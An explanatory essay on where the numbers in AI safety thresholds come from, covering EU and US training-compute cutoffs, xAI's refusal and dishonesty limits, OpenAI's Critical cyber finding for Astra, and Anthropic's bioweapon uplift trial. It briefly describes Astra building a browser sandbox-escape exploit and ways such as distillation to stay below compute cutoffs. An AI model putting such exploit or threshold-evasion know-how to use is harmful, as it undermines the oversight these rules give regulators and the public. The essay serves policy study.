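# Where the numbers in AI safety thresholds come from

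## What a safety threshold is and what its number has to do

A safety threshold is a condition, stated in advance, that triggers an action, such as stronger safeguards or a report to a regulator, when an AI model meets it. The European Union's AI Act contains one. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the Act treats any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) as posing "systemic risk" and puts stricter duties on its provider. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication inside a computer. The number in a threshold, here 10^25, is the cutoff. The quantity it applies to, here training compute, is the indicator, which people can measure and use as a proxy for a risk they cannot measure directly.

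Companies write thresholds too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

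The condition should be fixed beforehand because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list preventing such motivated reasoning among the arguments for stated limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a practical reason in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Safeguards against biological or cyber misuse may take a long time to build, so a developer needs to know early what will require them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a threshold should be worded so that several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on the same model. The word "dangerous" is too vague for that. A number might be precise enough, but evaluators could agree on it even if it had little to do with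 danger.

### From a harm to a cutoff

Any such number is part of a chain with five links: a harm to avoid, a scenario that leads to it, an indicator, a cutoff on the indicator, and an action. In an invented example, a town lies beside a river, behind a levee. The harm is that residents drown. The scenario is that the river rises over the levee at night. The indicator is the height of the water at a gauge on the bridge, the cutoff is 4.0 metres, and the action is to sound a siren so that people leave.

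Each link can fail while the other four hold. The council may have guarded against the wrong harm, if few people in this town drown in floods but many fall ill afterwards from contaminated wells. The water may come down a side stream behind the houses and never pass the levee. The gauge may stand just below a weir that lowers its reading. A warning at four metres may leave residents one hour to get out when they need three. Residents may also sleep through the siren.

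A gauge that reads to the millimetre would not fix any of this, because the town's cutoff would still be set on the wrong water if the flood came down the side stream.

AI cutoffs have the same weakness, usually in the link between scenario and indicator. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One of the two ways a model can cross it depends on a speed-up that would "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two, so that a ninefold yearly gain becomes something like an 81-fold one. But someone must first construct a measure of aggregate capability, and the policy requires only that automation be a "plausible" explanation for a substantial part of the speed-up. Although the factor of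 two is exact, applying it therefore takes judgement about both what to measure and what caused the speed-up.

### Four families of number, and where to find them

The published cutoffs fall into four families, according to what they measure.

Training compute is the easiest to count, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is an indirect measure of harm. Frontier Model Forum experts point out that more compute has so far gone with more capable models, but that better algorithms can produce a risky system with less of it. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

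Capability test results are a closer measure. They include the share of test tasks a model completes (its pass rate) and the difference a model makes to people attempting a task (uplift). They also include estimates of what a model could do at work. For example, the other way to cross Anthropic's research threshold is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5.

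Refusal rates measure a model's behaviour rather than its ability. Last December, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that allowed a model to go into service only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The framework also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. Neither figure still applies, because xAI (2026) replaced the framework in June with one whose rules for accepting a risk refer to "appropriate safety margins" without giving figures for them.

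The last family, trigger scores, applies to single messages. A classifier, a program that sorts text, rates each message for how likely it is to concern, say, a weapon, and at a certain score the system blocks the message or sends it for review. A trigger score may be applied millions of times a day, whereas a compute cutoff applies once in the life of a model. Developers often describe the filter without giving the score. In 2025, for example, xAI described filters that decline to answer "when activated" but did not say what score activates them.

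These numbers appear in three kinds of document. Company frameworks state the thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, give the test results that the company compared with its thresholds. Laws also contain numbers, but at different points on the chain. The EU's 10^25 is a cutoff on an indicator, while California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reprints, quantifies the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The bill requires large developers to publish thresholds for the capabilities that could pose such a risk, but leaves them to work out which indicator and cutoff correspond to that level of harm.

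In December 2025, METR counted twelve published company frameworks and found that nine had capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. Those nine were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. Anthropic and xAI have rewritten their frameworks since METR's count.

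Not all nine frameworks with thresholds set numerical cutoffs. Microsoft deliberately keeps its capability thresholds qualitative, and METR names only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The thresholds for cyberattacks vary in how specific they are. Google DeepMind's depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for severe. Meta's covers the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Magic's includes a tenfold fall in the cost of discovering a new flaw. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, requires that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks from start to finish when given only a goal. OpenAI's definition gives no number for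 "many".

### Too early or too late

A cutoff can go wrong in two ways. The town can sound its siren on a night when the river stays inside the levee, or sound it after the water is in the streets. Lowering the cutoff from 4.0 metres to 3.5 means fewer late alarms but more needless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To get fewer of both, the town needs a better indicator, such as a second gauge upstream. The same holds for training compute. The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that a compute cutoff may miss small models with harmful capabilities and also overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones, and no choice of cutoff fixes both problems.

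On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluation had shown that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's evidence included an attack that Astra had built against a web browser. Opening one file let the attack break out of the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer itself.

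The two announcements came 25 days apart. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure before acting, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model at full speed without the safeguards its own rules require. If the September verdict had gone the other way, the slowdown would have been a false alarm that still used up resources. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Caution has drawbacks even after the verdict. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and such a limit also shuts out defenders who would use those features to find and fix flaws.

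OpenAI's two verdicts, "cannot rule out" and "meets", correspond to two different cutoffs. Testers judge that a model lacks the capability if it scores below the rule-out cutoff, and that it has the capability if it scores above the higher rule-in cutoff. The two cutoffs often need different tests. A quiz on laboratory technique is easier than making a pathogen, so a model that fails the quiz can hardly guide a beginner through the work, provided that the testers got its best performance and the quiz was long enough to keep statistical error small. But passing the quiz shows only that the model knows the answers, so to rule the capability in, testers have to watch the model, or a person using it, do something close to the real task.

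A model can stay between the two cutoffs for a long time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February (Anthropic 2026), described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, especially because stronger models come out before such long studies finish.

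Like OpenAI, Anthropic responded to its doubt by putting the safeguards in anyway. It also concluded that capability levels set in advance are "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and in version 3.4 it writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is candid, and probably right about the state of testing. But a threshold is partly meant to prevent motivated reasoning, and a developer that chooses the deciding test after the model exists loses that protection.

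Evidence can show how often a cutoff will produce each kind of error, but how many false alarms one missed disaster is worth is a value judgment. Suppose that an evacuation costs the town €100,000 and, if the flood comes, prevents €10 million of loss. The council should sound the siren whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 1 in 100. A resident who reads the same gauge but puts the loss at €100 million, because it includes lives, will want the siren at 1 in 1,000. For AI, Koessler and colleagues break this disagreement into three parts: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these.

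It matters who chooses the threshold, because the developer bears the losses from acting too early, while much of the harm from acting too late falls on other people. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to respond to 98 statements about thresholds. The respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, that companies may underestimate risks, knowingly or not, to stay below a threshold, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

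### Derived numbers and conventional ones

The town could have arrived at 4.0 metres in two ways. An engineer might have calculated it. The lowest point of the levee stands at 5.2 metres, the river has never risen faster than 0.4 metres an hour, and the town needs three hours to empty, so the siren must sound when the river reaches 5.2 − (3 × 0.4) = 4.0 metres. This is a derived number, which means it follows from stated premises that anyone can check. If a later storm raises the river at 0.6 metres an hour, the same calculation lowers the cutoff to 3.4 metres.

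Or the council might have needed a figure quickly and chosen 4 metres because the next town uses it. That is a conventional number, one that people agree on because they need some number. The siren sounds at the same moment either way, but if the river changes, the council can't use the convention to work out what the new threshold should be.

Koessler and colleagues describe one way to derive a capability threshold for AI. Someone first sets the level of tolerable risk, for instance as a limit on expected harm (the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success). Analysts then model how a capability could lead to that harm and set the threshold at the capability where the risk would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform the choice of threshold, not dictate it, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. The experts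 surveyed by Schuett and colleagues broadly agreed that thresholds should be justified, but reached no consensus on how to justify any particular one.

In the meantime, a conventional cutoff can be useful. Nobody derived 18 as the voting age, but a country needs a cutoff that everybody knows in advance and no official can change for a particular voter. A conventional cutoff for AI can likewise hold competitors to the same rule and stop a developer from changing it after seeing the results. xAI didn't explain why it set its limit at 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and the figure doesn't show how much harm a model at 1 in 25 would do. But anyone with access to the test questions could have checked whether a given Grok model met the limit. To check a model against the wording that replaced it, they would first have to ask xAI what it means by "acceptable".

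## 10^25 and 10^26 operations: the training-compute cutoffs in law

The best-known cutoffs in AI law are 10^26 operations of training compute in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. Drafters and officials partly explained their aims, and the size of the models that existed in 2023 explains much of the rest, but neither cutoff comes with a calculation that starts from a level of harm.

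### 10^26: above every model of its day

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, it introduced the first working compute threshold. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train had to tell the federal government how it was protecting the model and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, wrongly gave the 10^26 total as operations per second.

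The order gave no reason for the figure. The day after the signing, the newsletter Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it arbitrary and noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reportedly taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the cutoff. Its writer knew of no released model above the cutoff. Judging by where the number sits, the drafters probably meant to leave existing models alone and cover the next generation. They meant the cutoff to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition.

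California State Senator Scott Wiener later gave a reason for the 10^26 cutoff. His Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, reused the number and added a second condition, that the model cost at least $100 million to build. After the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill, ABC News reported Wiener's reply that the cutoff excluded many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. The bill covered none of the publicly released models, which testers had already checked for highly hazardous capabilities.

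That is a good reason to put the cutoff somewhere above the largest model already tested. But it would support 8 × 10^25 or 10^27 equally well, because it doesn't depend on how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

California's governor vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law later that year, also use 10^26. Wiener's reason applies less well to these laws, because it depended on which models existed in the summer of 2024.

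### 10^25: the top of the market in December 2023

Bargaining seems to have shaped the EU's number, along with technical advice. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported in December 2023 that the deal on large models was close to a compromise the European Commission had proposed. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, favoured stricter rules for high-impact models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German association of AI companies, complained that the last round of talks had tightened the compute criterion for deciding which models faced the stricter rules.

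The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, says the 10^25 cutoff is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) could name only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others above the cutoff, and thought it too high for that reason.

The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the European threshold was about half of it. The US and the EU could have agreed on how dangerous a given model is and still set thresholds ten times apart, because the US wanted to hear about models that nobody had built yet and the EU wanted rules for the best ones already on sale.

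The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the provider can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider and bar it from citing its safeguards to escape the stricter tier, because that tier itself requires safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff for the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

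### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token. The usual way to estimate the work involved appears in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. This gives

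training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the European cutoff. With 16 trillion tokens, it gives 9.6 × 10^24, just under the cutoff. Nobody would expect one of these models to be much more dangerous than the other. Nobody can measure compute precisely enough to be sure of the difference, either. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that reports 1.02 × 10^25 may have used anything from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25.

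The formula works well for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more, which includes the extra work of processing long texts. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters go into the formula.

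The other method is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second. At 50% of that speed, the share the Commission assumes in its own examples, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training at each cutoff. Clark assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed with faster low-precision arithmetic. On those assumptions, 10^25 operations cost $6.9 million and 10^26 cost $69.4 million. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to cover bugs and hardware failures, which gave $10.4 million and $104 million. The higher figure is almost the same as the $100 million in Wiener's bill, so at 2024 prices the bill's two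 conditions set nearly the same threshold.

Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

### Three smaller cutoffs

Biden's order had a second, much lower cutoff of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The order named biological weapons among its concerns but did not explain the figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* justifies a lower cutoff on the grounds that specialised models can be dangerous even when they are small. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with large language models. When researchers changed MegaSyn,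 a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These cases support a separate cutoff for biology, but not 10^23 in particular. The article also warns that models in some fields may need so little compute that no such cutoff would restrict much.

The EU uses a separate cutoff of 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and falls under the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission has explained how it chose this figure. The preamble to the Act treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission took eight widely used models of roughly that size, estimated their compute, and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's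 *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that the Act should not cover several of its original examples, which academic and other non-commercial groups had trained purely for research.

The 10^23 cutoff comes closest of all the compute cutoffs to a derived number, although the billion parameters it is based on are themselves a convention. The conversion from parameters to operations is also rough. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below 10^23. Another has only 600 million and exceeds it, because its developer used about eleven times as much text. The Commission allows for such exceptions by treating the cutoff as only an indication. For example, a program that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

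Under the last cutoff, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses adapt existing models and that small changes should not burden them unduly. The guidelines make the cutoff relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes proportionally more operations, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally. They also say that a modification this large should change the model significantly, but none of these reasons explains why the fraction is a third.

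To reach a third of the original training compute with Llama 3.1 405B, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the cutoff for a new model with systemic risk. Much smaller changes can matter. Erben and colleagues examine one stage in the making of Tülu 405B, a further-trained version of that Llama model. In this stage, developers train the model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. It took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training. The model's average test score rose only slightly, but Erben and colleagues warn that methods like this, which need little compute, can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that bear on systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third today and describes the rule as forward-looking.

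### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers can forecast training compute because large runs need chips and money set aside in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the final run starts. At that point the regulator learns that a large model is coming but little about its risks, because there is no model to test yet.

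Outsiders can also check the figure. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute by both methods, because a false total would then have to fit the parameters and tokens as well as the chips and hours. Cloud companies have records of what their customers ran. A model that performs far better than its declared compute would predict is also a reason to investigate. These checks work less well on a developer that declares nothing, and the researchers doubt that regulators could find every hidden run without new laws or international agreements.

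Compute also tracks cost, so a high cutoff spares universities and small firms. It tracks ability too, at least on average. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Particular skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, scored near zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often what matters in practice, and that more surprises should be expected. If nobody can predict which skills will appear at a new scale, it makes sense to examine every model that reaches it.

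Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz asked what would happen if a model that could cure cancer needed 10^26 operations to train. Biden's order would have let its developer continue after reporting the model and sharing test results, so the objection would be much stronger against a ban.

### What compute misses

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better training methods for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held from December 2023 to December 2026, there would have been four doublings, so an ability that once took 10^25 operations would now take about 6 × 10^23, well below a legal cutoff still set at 10^25.

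A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning" models do more computing for each answer, which the Act doesn't count because it happens after the model goes into use. According to the same article, many methods for improving a finished model help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European cutoff, would perform like one trained with 10^26.

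Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates a further gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 5 trillion tokens of text, which its developer uses to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 10^24 operations (two per parameter per token). These count towards the small model's total if the text stays private. Training the small model takes another 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the cutoff, even though the small model owes much of its ability to a training run of 10^25. If one company makes both models, the regulator at least knows about the larger one. If the large model belongs to a different company, the maker of the small one may never have to notify anyone.

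The Commission can still designate such a model, but somebody has to notice it first, and by then the advance warning is gone.

How much these objections matter depends on what the cutoff is for. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose paper ABC News quotes, found "no clear scientific support" for compute as a proxy for risk and expected the existing thresholds to fail. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, granted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what they should, but called compute "sort of the best thing we have". Hooker's criticism refutes the idea that danger starts at 10^25 operations, but it is weaker against using the cutoff only to select models for testing, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) objects to compute as the measure but accepts that the law needs a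 clear line, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the rules apply to them.

### Raise it, lower it or let it move

A compute threshold used as a filter has to leave most models below it. When the EU chose 10^25, a handful of models exceeded it. By May 2026 more than 30 did, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report of figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs. That count is rough because developers rarely publish their training compute. Forecasts were even less certain. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

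*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reported no known model above 10^26 operations, but that cutoff is now within reach. In July 2024, xAI's data centre in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips. At half their top speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

France and Germany, which had bargained over the European cutoff, were pushing by July 2025 to raise it and ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the cutoff itself, and the Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes that necessary. In February 2026 a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on other criteria for systemic risk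 had slipped down the list, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The cutoff in the EU's AI Act still appears to be 10^25 operations. Parliament and Council amended the Act in May 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated this October, attributes the amendments to practical problems such as missing technical standards. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August.

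There are reasons to move the number in either direction. It could be lowered because better training methods mean that abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 now take less compute, or raised because there are more and more models. The Act's definition favours raising it, since "high-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a level that rises over time. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after newer models overtake it, unless defences have improved.

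Erben and colleagues recommend raising the cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26 operations because they think 10^25 now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would review the cutoff twice a year and use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. They also consider a cutoff that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep up with the technology, but developers could not plan around it, and the leading companies could shift it by choosing what to disclose.

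Even a cutoff of 10^26 would soon be too low to catch only the same small group of models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the cutoff would have to rise tenfold about every year and a half. If that growth had continued and the EU had raised its cutoff to match since December 2023, the cutoff would now be between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27.

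The range of 10 to 20 comes mainly from how many models a regulator can handle. Erben and colleagues write that each assessment may take substantial expertise and that an enforcement office has limited staff. By the same reasoning, an office with twice the staff could justify a lower cutoff. This basis is stated more openly than that of most compute cutoffs, and anyone who knows the office's capacity can check it. However, it doesn't establish whether models ranked below the top 20 are safe.

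## 2.8 times and 5 times: how much help with a biological weapon is too much

An uplift trial is a more direct measure of what a person could do with a model than training compute, which gives regulators little information about this. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. If the group with the model scores twice as high, the uplift is 2×.

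In May 2025, Anthropic published two uplift cutoffs for help with biological weapons. The risk would stay acceptable at 2.8× or less, and an uplift of 5× or more would bring significant additional risk. Its new model, Claude Opus 4, was measured at 2.53×, but Anthropic still put stronger safeguards on it.

### The trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two outside firms, had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards, since refusals would have hidden how much help the model could give. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

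The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Dividing by the control score gives uplifts of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded scores.) All participants, with or without a model, made critical errors.

The trial was meant to help decide whether Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold in Anthropic's policy. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. The figures 2.8 and 5 quantify "significantly". A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous answers.

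Few developers had run a comparable trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one earlier with GPT-4.

### Where 2.8 and 5 came from

Anthropic's only published reason for the two cutoffs is that its "threat analysis" indicated them, and it has not published that analysis. A figure like 2.8 looks more like the result of a calculation than a convention, and Anthropic mentions a "probabilistic model" behind its estimates of real-world uplift. But outsiders can't check the calculation without knowing its premises. A later section covers public attempts to derive such a cutoff.

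The figures also came from a different kind of test. Anthropic had already used them in the system card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it explained that they referred to a "real-world" uplift trial. It applied them to a written test to be conservative. A real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence, so a model that greatly improves a plan may improve the whole attempt less.

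That is plausible, but a written test could also understate the uplift that matters. Suppose an attempt has three steps and fails if any one of them fails. A novice has a 40% chance of getting each step right alone and a 60% chance with a model. A test that averages marks over the steps would show an increase by a factor of 1.5, but the chance of getting all three right rises from 6.4% to 21.6%, a factor of almost 3.4.

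The rubric scores also don't measure how many plans would have worked. Everyone in the trial made critical errors, so that number might have been zero in every group.

### A cutoff of 125%

Five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether a model had to raise people's scores to 125% before Anthropic would see significant additional risk. They allowed that the figure could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores.

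If scores cannot exceed 100%, perfect plans from everyone in the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of only 4×. A group could reach the lower cutoff of 2.8× by scoring 70%. The trial could therefore help rule out the capability, but no result could have demonstrated it by the 5× standard.

Anthropic gave an alternative to 5×, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term in its account of the trial. The natural reading is the difference between the two groups' scores. If so, the two upper cutoffs are equal only when the control group scores 20%, because 5 × 20% and 20% + 80% both make 100%. Anthropic does not state this, and it is an inference from the arithmetic. The control group actually scored 25%, so a raw uplift of 0.8 would require a score of 105%, which is also impossible.

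Ho and Berg suggest another formula, which divides the difference by the score of the group with the model. An uplift of 5× then equals a raw uplift of 0.8 whatever the control group scores, since (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. They find this definition less natural, but the exact match makes it the more likely one. It doesn't solve the 125% problem, because it makes the two cutoffs equivalent.

A third possibility is that "raw uplift" is a loose name for an older cutoff. Before testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had committed to treating an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. That cutoff is 3.2 times the control score, and the group using Opus 4 scored 17 points below it.

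Another weakness of ratios is that they depend heavily on the control group's score. A model that raises the score from 10% to 28% stays within the lower cutoff of 2.8 times, and so does one that raises it from 36% to 100%, although the first leaves people with a mostly wrong plan and the second gives them a perfect one.

### How certain was 2.53?

The uplift would have been 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, or if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% instead of 63%. With 8 to 10 people in a group, chance alone could easily shift an average that far.

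The uncertainty in the 2.53 ratio depends on what ± means, which Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't explain. It may be the standard deviation, which measures how much the participants' scores differ from one another. If it is, and if each group had nine people who worked separately, the standard error is 13 / √9, or about 4.3 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a small group's average and the average of a very large one. Here it is 17% of the control score and 7% of the Opus 4 score, which gives the ratio a relative error of √(0.17² + 0.07²), or about 19%. A 95% confidence interval around 2.53, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the figure is a ratio, runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

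If ± marks a 95% interval around each average, the interval around the ratio is wider, from about 1.4 to 4.4. The ± is unlikely to mean the standard error. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of 39, and a control group that averages 25% could hardly reach that unless nearly everyone scored 0% or 100%. Both plausible intervals include 2.8, so the trial couldn't show which side of the lower cutoff Opus 4 was on.

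Grading adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the same model's figure fell by about a quarter, to 1.53×. That is a larger relative change than the gap between 2.53× and 2.8×, which is about 10%.

### Below the cutoff, with safeguards anyway

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed the company to keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Opus 4's result of 2.53× was under 2.8×, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out.

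It also had evidence from Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model over three days. They noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of the automated biology tests, which the next section covers, also showed improvement.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. Its policy allowed it to apply them as a precaution, and acting early gave it time to develop and test them before it was sure to need them. If further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the safeguards.

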